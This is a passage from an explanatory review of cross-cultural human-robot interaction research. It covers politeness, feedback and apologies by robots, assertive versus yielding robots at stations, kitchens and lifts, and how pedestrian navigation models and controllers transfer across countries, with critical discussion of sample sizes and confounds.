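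The participants were 48 Chinese students and 16 each from the United States, Germany and South Korea, all at a Chinese university, and everything was in English. Chinese participants trusted the implicit adviser more than Americans did (5.9 against 4.5 out of 7). In a separate comparison with Germans, Chinese participants accepted 77% of the implicit adviser's conflicting recommendations, while Germans accepted 39%. Chinese and Western participants did not differ significantly in how they responded to explicit advice.

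Koreans accepted explicit advice more often than Chinese participants did (54% against 37%) and trusted the explicit adviser more, so they didn't fit the division between East and West. Li and colleagues attribute this to decades of American influence on South Korea. That may be right, but they offered it as a reason for their prediction and didn't test it separately.

These figures also show how unstable the results of small experiments can be. Each comparison had only eight people per nationality. Averaged over all three pairings, Chinese participants accepted 47% of implicit recommendations, slightly fewer than the 53% of explicit ones. If those who heard from a "German" accepted 77%, the other Chinese participants who received hints must have averaged about 32%. Only the adviser's supposed nationality differed, not the hints, so either that nationality had a very large effect or the gap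 arose by chance.

The adviser's nationality also complicates comparisons between the countries. The German participants received advice from a supposed Chinese partner, and the Chinese participants from a supposed German one. The Germans may have been unimpressed by the hints, or they may have expected something different from a Chinese student.

### Praise and criticism in three neighbouring countries

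Dividing cultures into East and West predicts little difference between Denmark, Germany and Poland. All three count as individualist on Hofstede's scale, and Erin Meyer's *The Culture Map*, a popular guide for managers, classes all three as direct. In *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots*, Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020) checked whether people in these countries give feedback in the same way and like the same feedback from a robot.

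For *Using Robots to Study the Perception of Feedback Cross-culturally*, Depka Prondzinska and Fischer (2020) began by collecting examples of feedback. Three helpers in each country described two business ideas to friends or relatives and asked for their opinions. One idea was a company that brings people together to share meals, and the other was a shop selling clothes for cats. The total was 18 people, six per country. The researchers noted whether speakers strengthened their judgements with words such as "absolutely" or softened them with phrases such as "not quite".

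| Country | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Sometimes strengthened, sometimes softened | Always softened, and often indirect |
| Germany | Often softened | Sometimes strengthened, and more openly stated |
| Poland | Strengthened | Softened, and always indirect |

Danes and Poles presented their feedback as personal opinion and spent more time creating a friendly atmosphere. Germans kept to the topic and discussed it from several angles.

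A typical Polish compliment was "You have done great". It addresses the listener and exaggerates a little, so it appeals directly to positive face, the wish for approval. The German equivalent was "The task was done pretty well", which praises the work without mentioning who did it and so does less for the listener's self-image.

Danish speakers could be blunt in the researchers' other experiment, which was about bad news. Asked what they would tell a customer who wanted almond chocolate, one wrote, "We don't have it, we have problems with the supplier." In Brown and Levinson's scheme this is speaking outright, with no apology or softening. Other Danes did apologise, so the bluntness was only a tendency. The Danes who criticised the business ideas, however, were gentle. The theory can explain the difference, because criticism of an idea reflects on the person who had it, while a missing delivery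 doesn't reflect badly on the customer.

Fischer and Depka Prondzinska then wrote three versions of praise and three of criticism in English, one of each based on the patterns from each country. A small humanoid called EZ-bot delivered them on video in an American male voice. People in all three countries did two online tasks about leadership that had no obvious right answers. The robot praised them after the first task and criticised them after the second, regardless of how they had done. Each time, they rated the robot on qualities such as how motivating, polite, empathetic and dominant it seemed. The researchers collected 236 complete responses, and between 19 and 31 people from each country saw each version.

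The best wording often wasn't the local one:

- Polish praise did suit Poles best, and they found it significantly more motivating, empathetic and entertaining.
- Danish praise went down better with Germans than with Danes, though Germans also found it more dominant.
- Poles rated German praise as more motivating, friendly and polite than Germans did.
- German criticism was the least popular in every country, including Germany, and Danes gave it the lowest ratings.
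- Polish criticism got similar, positive ratings everywhere.

With groups of this size, two averages had to differ by roughly half a standard deviation or more to reach significance, so the significant differences were fairly large in these samples. Fischer and Depka Prondzinska describe at least eleven, but chance could explain some of them. Six ratings of six texts, compared across three pairs of countries, make 108 tests, and about five of those would be significant even if the countries didn't differ at all.

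The order of the messages may also have affected the ratings. The German criticism always came right after the friendly, humorous Danish praise, so its bluntness may have been a shock. The mild Polish criticism may have been a relief because it always came right after the lukewarm German praise. This contrast could partly explain the low ratings for the German criticism.

The original speakers were also talking to friends or relatives, while the robot was assessing strangers. In Brown and Levinson's formula, greater social distance calls for more caution, so a German who is frank about a friend's cat shop might not be frank about a stranger's test. Six people from northern Germany are also weak evidence of a national style.

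### People may like apologies they wouldn't make

The bad-news experiment shows more directly why a robot shouldn't just copy local speech. The researchers became interested in the subject at a university IT desk in Denmark, where staff told people "we can't help you" without first giving the apology that Fischer, who grew up in Germany, expected. The researchers asked Danes and Germans to write what they would say about a late train, the missing chocolate and the last bus of the day. Danes more often stated only the facts, while Germans more often added words such as "unfortunately" or "I'm sorry".

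In the second stage, people chose a type of chocolate for an imaginary year's supply and watched EZ-bot announce that their choice was unavailable. EZ-bot just gave the reason and told them to choose again in one version, and also expressed regret four times in the other. Of the 1,195 people who opened the questionnaire, 372 finished it: 196 native speakers of German, 55 of English, 40 of Danish and 81 of other languages.

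Overall, participants found the robot friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging when it expressed regret. The difference in friendliness and politeness was largest among the Danes, who use fewer such expressions themselves. This suggests that people may prefer a robot that apologizes even if they don't need apologies from colleagues. Alternatively, the Danes who take part in online surveys may differ from those who work at help desks.

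Fischer and Depka Prondzinska also conclude that expressions of regret sound formal to Danes, but their results don't support this. Danes rated the robot's formality differently from the other groups whether or not it expressed regret, and expressing regret had no detectable effect on formality ratings.

### An apology to Arabic and English speakers

In a 2014 experiment, Salem and colleagues compared 48 native Arabic speakers with 44 native English speakers, all living in Qatar. The robot was a mannequin's torso with a monitor for a head. According to Lim and colleagues, it sometimes had to admit that it didn't know something, either bluntly or with an apology ("I am sorry but I don't know"). Arabic speakers preferred the apologetic robot. They also rated it as warmer and closer to them than English speakers did, and were more willing to accept it as a member of their own group.

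Culture seems to have had a larger effect than politeness, since the main differences Lim and colleagues describe are between the two groups of listeners rather than a benefit of the apology to everyone. This ranking is tentative because their review doesn't give effect sizes. People also appeared to remember the exchange less accurately when the robot was polite, which would be a serious drawback for a robot that gives directions or medical instructions.

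Whether regret or language group matters more can depend on the quality people are rating. In the chocolate experiment, the published statistics imply that regret accounted for about 6% of the variation in friendliness ratings, while the language groups didn't differ significantly. For warmth, regret accounted for 2% and language group for about 9%.

Within a single country, politeness can clearly affect how people respond to robots. In *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots* (Saeki and Ueda, 2024), 80 people in Japan read scenarios in which a robot or a human helped them at a shop or hospital. They preferred polite helpers to casual ones even when the help didn't quite work, although in that case politeness made less difference for robots than for humans. But in an earlier experiment that Saeki and Ueda describe, a healthcare robot's politeness made people less inclined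 to comply with its request, because they felt they had less to lose by refusing.

### Whether the difference is in the language

In most of these comparisons, the people in different countries also speak different languages. A translation can't be exactly as polite as the original, so a difference between countries may come from the wording rather than from the people who hear it.

Suppose an apology adds three points of politeness in Arabic but its translation adds only one in English, and that every listener likes a robot half a point more for each point of politeness. The apology then raises liking by 1.5 points among Arabic speakers and by 0.5 among English speakers. An experimenter would conclude that Arabic speakers care three times as much about politeness, even though both groups care about it equally.

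The chocolate experiment shows how easily this could happen. A final "sorry" sounds natural in English but not in German, so the researchers put an extra "unfortunately" inside the German sentence. The verb forms that told people they would have to choose again can also sound polite on their own. The robot's Danish voice may have been worse, because developers of synthetic speech have less Danish to train on. The rating scales also needed translation, and the German "warmherzig" may not mean quite the same as the English "warm".

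The language used may have affected the ratings. Danes and Germans, who used versions in their own languages, rated the robot as less warm than native English speakers did. The 81 people with other first languages used the English version and also rated the robot as warmer than the Danes and Germans did. They came from many backgrounds, so their agreement with the native English speakers looks more like an effect of the English questionnaire or voice than of a shared culture.

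Li and colleagues and the feedback experiment both avoided translation by using English for everyone, but this created other problems. The Americans in Li and colleagues' experiment read their own language, while the Chinese, Germans and Koreans read a foreign one, in which hints are often harder to catch. A Dane who hears a Danish joke in an American accent isn't getting the full Danish strategy. The method also leaves out people who don't speak English, who may differ most from those included.

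Researchers can instead vary the language within one population. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) first compared Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon with English-speaking ones in the United States, using 96 participants. Rhetorical skill increased a robot's credibility more in Arabic than in English, but both country and language differed between the groups. In a second experiment with 32 people, the robots spoke either the local Arabic dialect or Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and writing. Practical knowledge and rhetorical skill mattered most when the robot used the dialect. The form of the language can therefore change how people respond to the same kind of speech, even when nationality stays the same.

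Translation can't explain every cultural difference. The Danes, Germans and Poles heard identical English recordings and still rated them differently, as did Li and colleagues' participants, who read identical messages. Fluency might explain those differences.

A better test would first have people in each country rate how polite and how clear each sentence is. Researchers could then match the sentences on those ratings before comparing how much people liked them, and test bilingual people in both languages. Li and colleagues found that participants rated the explicit advice as more direct than the hints (5.1 against 3.7 out of 7), but reported only averages across all four nationalities. Separate averages would have shown whether all four groups found the hints equally indirect.

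How much a designer needs to separate the effects of language and culture depends on which languages the robot will speak. If a robot in Doha will always speak Arabic to Arabic speakers and English to English speakers, the designer can test each complete version on the people who will hear it, without separating the two effects. If the robot will speak English to everybody, a preference that Arabic speakers showed for an apology in Arabic may not apply.

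## Robots that insist and robots that give way

Someone who ignores a robot's advice, whether direct or indirect, usually loses little. But when a cleaning robot needs to clean the spot where a person is standing, one of them has to give way. Cleaning robots currently tend to stop and wait, which offends nobody but can leave them stuck wherever people gather.

### Fifteen ways to get past someone

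In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) studied two such conflicts. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, imagined blocking a cleaner's way while putting luggage into a station locker. In the second, 93 people imagined preparing food for a party due to start in 15 minutes when a robot began to vacuum the kitchen. Participants watched short videos of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, the humanoid Pepper and a larger robot driving towards them, then read what each robot did or said next. They also judged the same behaviour from people, such as a human cleaner or someone they lived with.

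The researchers took the strategies from work on negotiation and persuasion. These are the ones for the station:

| Kind | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| No request | Stopped and waited |
| Reasons | Explained that it had to clean, or pointed out that people would get a clean station |
| Courtesy | Asked "Would you please clear the way for me?", apologised, or gave thanks |
| Feeling | Joked that moving would bring good weather, or called itself "just a poor cleaner" |
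| Attention | Promised public thanks, or got louder so that bystanders noticed |
| Pressure | Said "Step aside!", repeated "Get out of the way!" three times, or threatened to call security |
| Movement | Edged closer, or drove up until it touched the luggage |

In the kitchen, the researchers replaced the two attention strategies with a humbler form of thanks and the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which the robot makes a small request (step aside) before the real one (leave the kitchen). The robot's threat there was to go on strike.

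Participants found no strategy more acceptable than waiting, though giving reasons and being polite were about as acceptable. Pressure was less acceptable, less trusted and more frightening. It also worked less well, although Babel and colleagues had expected it to work better because hard bargaining can win concessions between people. At the station, 86% of people said they would move for a robot that promised public thanks, but only 41% for one that got louder, and 11% refused the louder one outright. In the kitchen, about a third of people refused to obey commands and threats, and nine said they would switch off a pushy robot.

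Small changes in wording could turn a polite request into pressure. When a robot said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", which takes the person's agreement for granted, only 26% said they would leave, compared with 46% when it used the foot-in-the-door technique.

Who was asking also mattered. In the kitchen, people accepted threats, jokes and appeals to pity only from a member of the household, and they mostly rated the robots and a paid domestic helper alike. Equal standing in the home may therefore matter more than being human.

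These results come from what people said they would do after reading a sentence. Each participant saw only five of the fifteen strategies, so about 20 people judged each one at the station and 32 in the kitchen. The broad difference between courtesy and pressure is more reliable than the ranking of individual strategies.

### Why people moved for robots they disliked

At the station, people's willingness to move had no detectable correlation with how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour. Acceptance depended on whether the robot seemed polite and trustworthy, whereas compliance depended on who seemed to be in control of the situation ("interpersonal power"). When the robot used pressure, each extra point of perceived robot power on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a more compliant answer by four, which would raise a 50% chance of such an answer to 80%.

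In the kitchen, the link was reversed. When the robot was polite, an extra point of robot power multiplied the odds by 0.24, which would lower the same person's chance from 50% to 19%. Acceptance and compliance also had a moderate positive correlation in the kitchen.

Babel and colleagues suggest that a passer-by in a station feels watched and sees the robot as representing the cleaning company, whereas at home the person owns the robot, so a domineering one seems out of place. This is plausible, but the way the studies measured power makes it hard to be sure. One of the three questions asked who had asserted themselves, and someone who has just decided to move will probably name the robot, so part of the station result comes from the question itself. By the same logic, people who stayed put in their kitchens should have named themselves, yet they tended to credit the robot with more power.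 The same reversal would appear if the two studies had scored the scale in opposite directions, so researchers should repeat the comparison before designers rely on it.

The gap between acceptance and compliance at the station matters more in practice, because an operator who only counts how often people step aside won't find out how many of them resent it.

### A delivery robot at the lift

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), 335 native English speakers imagined arriving at a lift with heavy shopping and little time. A humanoid robot delivering food arrived too, and the lift could hold only one of them. Participants who let the robot go first had to sit in front of the screen for a real 30 seconds while the lift went up.

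The researchers varied the robot in three ways. Participants first read a text that described it as either submissive, meaning it would let people go first, or dominant, meaning it wouldn't always do so. The robot then either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered "Let me go first!", adding both times that the food was getting cold. Finally, it either waited or went in, regardless of what the participant had chosen. The table shows how many people chose to let it go first.

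| Description of the robot | What it then did | After a polite request | After a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | Waited | 68% | 50% |
| Submissive | Went first | 62% | 56% |
| Dominant | Went first | 83% | 65% |

People chose whether to let the robot go first before they saw what it did next, although they had already seen its behaviour in an earlier round where it made no request. In that round only 34–48% of each group let it go first, so the request made people more likely to give way.

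The polite request seems to have been more effective than the command. Averaged over the rows, 71% of people yielded to the request and 57% to the command. About 168 people heard each wording, so chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. Babel and colleagues conclude that the request was no more effective because they compared the wordings separately in each row, with fewer than 120 people per comparison, and none of the three differences reached significance. Describing the robot as dominant made a difference of about the same size as the wording did, 74% against 59%, although they conclude that expectations mattered more.

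It's also unclear why the description had this effect. People who read that the robot was dominant thought it was 75% likely to go first, while the other participants thought it was 30% likely. Some may have let it go first because they expected it to go anyway, which is closer to resignation than to cooperation.

People accepted and trusted the robot less when it gave commands and when it went first. Asking politely didn't make up for going first when people expected the robot to wait. People reacted worst when they had chosen to take the lift themselves and the robot drove in anyway. After a polite request, they averaged 5.6 on a scale of reactance (anger and resistance at being pushed around), compared with 2.4 for those who had agreed to let the robot go first.

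Participants also said they would yield more often to a human courier than to a robot that behaved the same way. When the courier asked politely and waited, the rates were 86% for the human and 68% for the robot. The comparison is rough, because participants saw the robot on video but only imagined the human.

Babel and colleagues suggest that society may need to stop treating service robots as inferiors if the robots are to work efficiently. Their data support the claim that people would then yield more, but not that people ought to. In this case, yielding keeps food warmer but makes people wait, including those who can't stand for long. The researchers raise this problem themselves, and say that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame.

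### Bystanders in Germany and Japan

None of these experiments compared countries. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared Germany and Japan, but its robot neither insisted nor gave way. The study focused on people who come across a robot without having asked for it or wanting to use it. Attention checks cut the sample from 427 to 345, leaving 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Everyone saw the same still picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high, read about meeting it, and rated from 1 to 7 whether they would accept such robots in their city.

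Both groups were positive, averaging 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen Japanese participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen German participant about 44% of the time. The countries differed more, by about half a standard deviation, on whether the robot seemed physically threatening, though both averages were fairly low (2.52 in Germany and 3.27 in Japan).

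Zeng and colleagues then estimated which of 20 other factors directly influenced acceptance. In the table, a positive number means the factor raised acceptance, and a dash means the analysis kept no direct link between the two.

| Factor | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms in favour of such robots | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Usefulness | 0.25 | – |
| Interest | 0.25 | – |
| Anger | −0.18 | – |
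| Trust | – | 0.31 |
| Surprise | – | 0.16 |
| Fear | – | −0.25 |

The researchers describe the German pattern as a mixture of function and feeling, and the Japanese one as trust and emotion. The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. They repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of the data and kept a link if it appeared in more than half of them, so a link found in 55% of the resamples for one country and 45% for the other would look like a national difference. Trust also had one of the two largest total effects in both countries once indirect routes were included, though in Germany it worked through other factors.

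The method infers causes from a survey taken at one time, using statistical patterns that suggest which answers depend on which. It can go wrong if something the survey didn't measure affects several answers. For instance, news of an accident could lower trust, raise fear and reduce acceptance without any of these causing the others.

Giving way is the safer behaviour in both Japan and Germany, but if the pattern holds, insistence might backfire differently in each. Pressure from the cleaning robots at the station made people more afraid, and the pushy delivery robot made them angry. Fear might reduce acceptance more in Japan, and anger more in Germany. A robot that edges towards people might be especially unwelcome in Japan, where participants already found a still picture more threatening.

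These results don't fit the popular idea that people in Japan are especially fond of robots. But Lifeboat Foundation's *Study shows people in Japan treat robots and AI agents more respectfully* reports research that seems to point the other way, with people in Western societies as the comparison. The article opens with the question of whether a person in a hurry, reaching a junction at the same time as a delivery vehicle, would expect the vehicle to stop even when it had right of way. The two findings are compatible, because someone can respect a robot's right of way and still prefer a city without robots, just as people at the station moved for robots whose behaviour they disliked.

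### Control and connection in the United States and China

People's willingness to give way to a machine may depend on whether they think they should control machines. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theory in cultural psychology that people with an independent view of the self see themselves as acting on their surroundings, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjusting to them. In a pilot study, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to choose pictures in which the environment influenced the person.

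The main survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about one of six future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors wildlife, and described their ideal version of it. The percentages below are derived from the published averages for questions with two options.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
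|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over the AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of a sense of connection with it (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want it to have autonomy rather than little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want it to interact on its own terms rather than people's | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The survey doesn't show that robots can be pushier in China. The groups differed much more on connection, where group membership explained 17% of the variation, than on control, where it explained 5%. Chinese participants still thought control was important, and nearly half wanted people to set the terms. Wanting to feel connected to a machine also doesn't mean wanting to yield to it, since people who are close often give way to each other. And participants were imagining an ideal system for people to use, not a stranger's robot blocking their path.

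A more cautious reading is that Chinese users may be happier with a robot that takes the initiative. A robot that asks them to move might suit them better than one that waits in silence, provided it accepts a refusal. The survey didn't test this, and Ge and colleagues note that they don't know whether stated preferences predict what people do with real systems.

The samples weren't closely matched. Men made up 70% of the Chinese group and 46% of the European American one, and the Chinese participants were almost nine years younger on average. The attention checks removed a third of the Chinese respondents but only a tenth of the European Americans. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, and when they put the excluded people back in.

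Treating a country as one group can hide differences within it. African Americans resembled European Americans on control but fell between the other two groups on connection and autonomy. A robot with a single "American" setting would miss that difference.

### Whom the robot gives way to

A robot can defer to the person in front of it, to the owner who sent it to do a job, or to someone of higher status than the others present. At home, the person in the way is usually the owner, but in a station they are different people, so each time the robot gives way to a passer-by, it delays the owner's work.

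In *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) found that how much authority people are seen to have over a robot depends on the robot's role. They asked 88 native German speakers to rate how much authority one party had over the other in short descriptions. Half read about robots and half about people. Participants rated people as having fairly high authority over robots at home and at work, and more over a robot colleague than over a human one. But they rated people as having little authority over a robot that inspected parking or controlled admission to a restaurant, much as they did for humans in the same jobs. The robot's authority seems to come from whoever it acts for. This fits Babel and colleagues' explanation of why people reacted differently in the station and the kitchen, although Lumer and Buschmeier's participants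 judged other people's relationships and didn't deal with a robot themselves.

Status is the least studied of the three. Lumer and Buschmeier varied the robot's job, and the two conflict papers varied its manner, but none varied the rank of the person in its way. They therefore can't show whether people expect a robot to give way more readily to a senior person, or whether that expectation is stronger in countries that score high on Hofstede's power distance.

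Suppose a restaurant has programmed its delivery robot to hurry, and the robot reaches the small lift in an office building just after Mina, who is on crutches. Then the chief executive of the firm upstairs, whom staff normally let go first, arrives. The robot takes the lift itself if it defers to its owner, lets Mina take it if it defers to whoever was there first, and lets the chief executive take it if it defers to status.

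The restaurant can decide how its own robot spends its time, but it has no claim on Mina's place in the queue, so the robot should wait. With 30-second rides, letting both people go first costs the restaurant one minute. The robot should also stay out of the matter between Mina and the chief executive. If it turned to the chief executive and said "After you", it would be giving away Mina's turn. Mina may wave the chief executive in, or the chief executive may hold the door for her, and they can settle it by whatever custom prevails in the building. A robot that gives up only its own place doesn't need to know anybody's rank or nationality. (In a corridor it would still need to know which side people pass on.)

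A robot that always waits, however, might never get upstairs at lunchtime. It can instead ask politely to go first, explain why its task is urgent, and accept a refusal. In the lift experiment, a polite request with a reason raised the share of people who let the robot go first from about 38% to 71%. If the robot were carrying blood for an operation, the patient's need would outweigh the convenience of anyone who could easily wait.

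Legal authority needs separate treatment from status. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* describes a video that spread online in September 2022, in which a delivery robot drove past police tape and through a crime scene. A robot that gives way only to people in its path can miss an order marked by tape, because the officers may be standing elsewhere. The robot should obey the tape even if stopping disrupts its owner's schedule or a bystander waves it through.

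## Navigation models trained in one place and tested in another

A robot has to know which side people pass on to keep out of their way in a corridor. Developers could write such rules by hand, but many now train navigation models on recordings of pedestrians or of people driving robots. A model's behavior then reflects the habits of the people recorded, the width of their corridors and the size of their crowds. If the model does worse in another country, a difference in any of these could be the reason.

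*Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a review, warns that findings from one region, robot or site may not hold elsewhere. Regions, robots and sites usually change together, so it's hard to tell which caused a problem.

### Pedestrians at seven sites

For *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight teams in five countries drove or pushed robots through crowds. All the teams except the one in Spain also filmed pedestrians from above, for 43.5 hours in total. Software tracked the pedestrians, and people then corrected its mistakes.

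| Site | Hours of overhead video | Paths tracked | Layouts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | 10.0 | 31,848 | Open areas, wide and narrow corridors |
| Miraikan science museum, Japan | 12.4 | 21,322 | Open areas, wide and narrow corridors |
| Keio University, Japan | 3.8 | 5,095 | Open areas |
| University of Bonn, Germany | 7.3 | 4,892 | Open areas |
| University of Michigan, US | 5.1 | 3,728 | Open areas, wide corridors |
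| George Mason University, US | 2.3 | 3,186 | Wide corridors |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | 2.7 | 1,987 | Wide and narrow corridors |

Singapore and Japan supplied 81% of the paths, and all the German paths come from one university. Six of the seven sites are campuses, so the recordings may poorly represent how people walk in a market or a railway station.

To find out which side people pass on, Marpally and colleagues recorded the relative positions of every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 m of each other, measured at their closest point. Two people who both keep right end up on each other's left. People in Germany and the United States usually kept right, while people in Japan and Singapore tended to keep left in open areas and wide corridors. Both habits match the side of the road on which people drive.

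The leftward tendency faded in narrow corridors, which have room for only one or two people abreast. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because people in Carnegie Mellon's narrow corridors still kept right. Crowding may also contribute, since the Asian sites were busier and people in dense crowds often form lines behind whoever is going their way. A robot that always kept left in a crowded corridor could drive against one of these lines.

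Distances varied less from place to place than the side on which people passed. In open areas, people left a similar amount of space in front of them everywhere, slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. Sorokowska and colleagues' survey measured something different, the distance at which people like to talk. When two people walk straight past each other in opposite directions, they are side by side at the closest point, so the frontal figure must come mainly from people who were following or cutting across one another. The researchers also left out encounters beyond 4 m, which makes the averages more alike.

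People had less space at their sides in corridors than in open areas. The researchers warn against attributing differences in side clearance to culture, because corridors with the same label could have different widths. Differences in walking speed are also hard to attribute to culture, because the pedestrians at Miraikan, who walked slowly, were visiting a museum.

### Why the predictions got worse

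A robot can plan a smoother route if it can predict where people are about to walk. Marpally and colleagues tested five prediction models that they had trained on ETH and UCY, two small, mostly outdoor datasets with a combined total of about 41 minutes of video and 1,400 paths. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds as 12 positions.

The main score is the average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted positions and the real ones. If a model is wrong by 0.1 m at the first position and the error grows steadily to 0.5 m at the last, its score is 0.3 m. Each model made 20 predictions per case, and the researchers counted only the best. This makes the models look more accurate than they would be on a robot, which has to act before it knows which prediction is best.

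| Model | ETH and UCY | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.34 m | 0.40 m | 0.75 m |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 m | 0.30 m | 0.54 m |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.22 m | 0.39 m | 0.71 m |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.22 m | 0.31 m | 0.56 m |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.21 m | 0.31 m | 0.54 m |

Every model did worse on ACME. The error of MoFlow, the newest, rose from 0.21 m to 0.31 m. These figures understate the decline, because ACME includes people standing still, whose positions are easy to predict. If they contributed almost no error, the last two columns imply that they made up about 45% of the ACME cases. ETH and UCY contain mostly moving people, so it is fairer to compare MoFlow's 0.21 m there with its 0.54 m for moving people in ACME.

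These failures don't show that the models had learned one culture's way of walking, because ACME also differs from ETH and UCY in how crowded its scenes are, how many are indoors, and what people are doing there. Someone wandering between museum exhibits is harder to predict than someone walking straight down a street, whatever their nationality.

Marpally and colleagues also tested a conventional route planner, which relies on geometry and has no training data. It failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, a dataset from the University of Texas at Austin, mainly because a pedestrian was occupying the spot it had to reach. So the crowds in ACME make navigation harder even for a program that wasn't trained on human behavior.

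Testing a model in a single new building can raise its error. For *TBD Pedestrian Data Collection* (Wang, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a team from Carnegie Mellon recorded pedestrians in a large indoor atrium. Models trained on ETH and UCY did better there than on their original data when the test included everybody, but worse when it included only moving people. A change of building could therefore explain the drop on ACME without a mixture of countries.

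Marpally and colleagues report one error figure for all of ACME, so we can't tell from their results whether predictions were worse in some countries than in others. A better test would be to train a model on pedestrians in Michigan and try it at both George Mason University and Bonn. If the error rose equally at both, the change of site would be the likely cause. If it rose much more in Bonn, culture would be a possible explanation, though researchers would need to test several German sites to rule out something peculiar to Bonn.

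### Two steering models and an American dataset

The researchers also tested ViNT and NoMaD, which steer a robot using images from its camera. For each model, they measured the distance between the end of its planned route and the end of the route a person had taken.

| Dataset | Where the teams recorded it | ViNT's final error | NoMaD's final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | Texas | 0.46 m | 0.79 m |
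| MuSoHu | Washington, DC area | 0.83 m | 1.53 m |
| ACME | Five countries | 0.85 m | 1.44 m |

The MuSoHu results undermine the case that models trained in America do badly abroad, though the rows for SCAND and ACME alone make it look strong. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MuSoHu, reports that it was recorded at George Mason University and elsewhere in and around Washington. ViNT did almost as badly on MuSoHu as on ACME, and NoMaD did slightly worse.

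SCAND was easy for the simpler reason that both models had trained on it. *ViNT* (2023) lists recordings from both of SCAND's robots among its training data. Low error on data a model has trained on is a poor baseline for judging how well it works in new places.

However, the similar errors on MuSoHu and ACME don't prove that culture has no effect. MuSoHu was recorded with cameras on the helmets of people walking, so its images bob up and down and are taken from higher up than most robots' images. This may have raised the errors on MuSoHu but not on ACME. If so, culture could have raised the errors on ACME, and the errors on the two datasets could still be similar.

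### The same five controllers in Michigan and Toulouse

Errors in metres also don't measure how people feel about a robot. The *Bi3* dataset (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) contains people's ratings as well as their movements, from an experiment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Toulouse, France. Two participants at a time carried blocks across a 3.5 m square to build towers while a robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 m per second. Each pair did the task five times, and the robot used a different method to predict their movements each time.

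Three of the controllers were simple. One ignored people, one assumed they would stay where they were, and one assumed they would keep the same speed and direction. The fourth, CoHAN, planned the robot's path and people's paths together, assuming people would cooperate. The fifth used the Human Scene Transformer (HST), a model trained on one street recording from UCY. Participants rated each controller from 1 to 9 on six words for discomfort, such as "scary" and "awkward", and six for competence.

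| Controller | Discomfort, Michigan | Discomfort, Toulouse | Competence, Michigan | Competence, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored people | 2.79 | 3.12 | 5.07 | 4.84 |
| Assumed people stood still | 2.73 | 2.42 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Assumed constant speed and direction | 2.87 | 2.35 | 4.89 | 5.27 |
| CoHAN | 2.95 | 3.20 | 4.76 | 4.48 |
| HST | 3.00 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 5.36 |

HST ranked last on both measures in Michigan and first on both in Toulouse, so a developer who tested only in Toulouse would have chosen the controller that Michigan participants liked least.

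The Michigan ranking is very uncertain, though. Participants there could keep their ratings out of the published dataset, which includes only 17 people from Michigan, compared with 40 from Toulouse. Each Michigan average for discomfort has a standard error of about 0.3 points, while the best and worst controllers are only 0.27 points apart. Comparisons between controllers may be somewhat more precise than this suggests, because the same people rated all five. If the Michigan order were random, Toulouse's favourite would have a one in five chance of coming last there. HST's discomfort score was 0.72 points higher in Michigan than in Toulouse, but the difference falls just short of significance even before correcting for comparisons across five controllers.

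The robots were also different. The one in Michigan was a Stretch, which is about 33 cm wide and weighs 24.5 kg. The one in Toulouse was a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg. In such a small space, a controller that suits one might not suit the other. Stratton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the robot from those of culture.

The fuller analysis of the experiment, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), includes 40 people from each site. Michigan participants reported more discomfort, despite having the smaller robot. They also did less to avoid it, and often reached around it to pick up or place a block. The Stretch then sometimes got stuck beside a table and blocked the person who needed to use the table. The researchers suspect that people found a small robot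 easier to ignore than a large one. The Michigan participants were also younger, which may have affected how they moved and what they tolerated.

Better predictions didn't reliably make people more comfortable. In Toulouse, CoHAN's predictions were about as accurate as those of the controller that assumed constant speed and direction, with average errors of 0.95 m and 0.93 m, but CoHAN's discomfort score was 3.20 and the other controller's was 2.35. HST did well in Toulouse after training on a single street scene from somewhere else. People at a new site can therefore accept a model that makes larger errors there and be annoyed by one that is fairly accurate. This makes ratings like those in Bi3 more useful than prediction errors for judging transfer, and developers can also use them to train a controller.

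### Bumping into people in the United States and Israel

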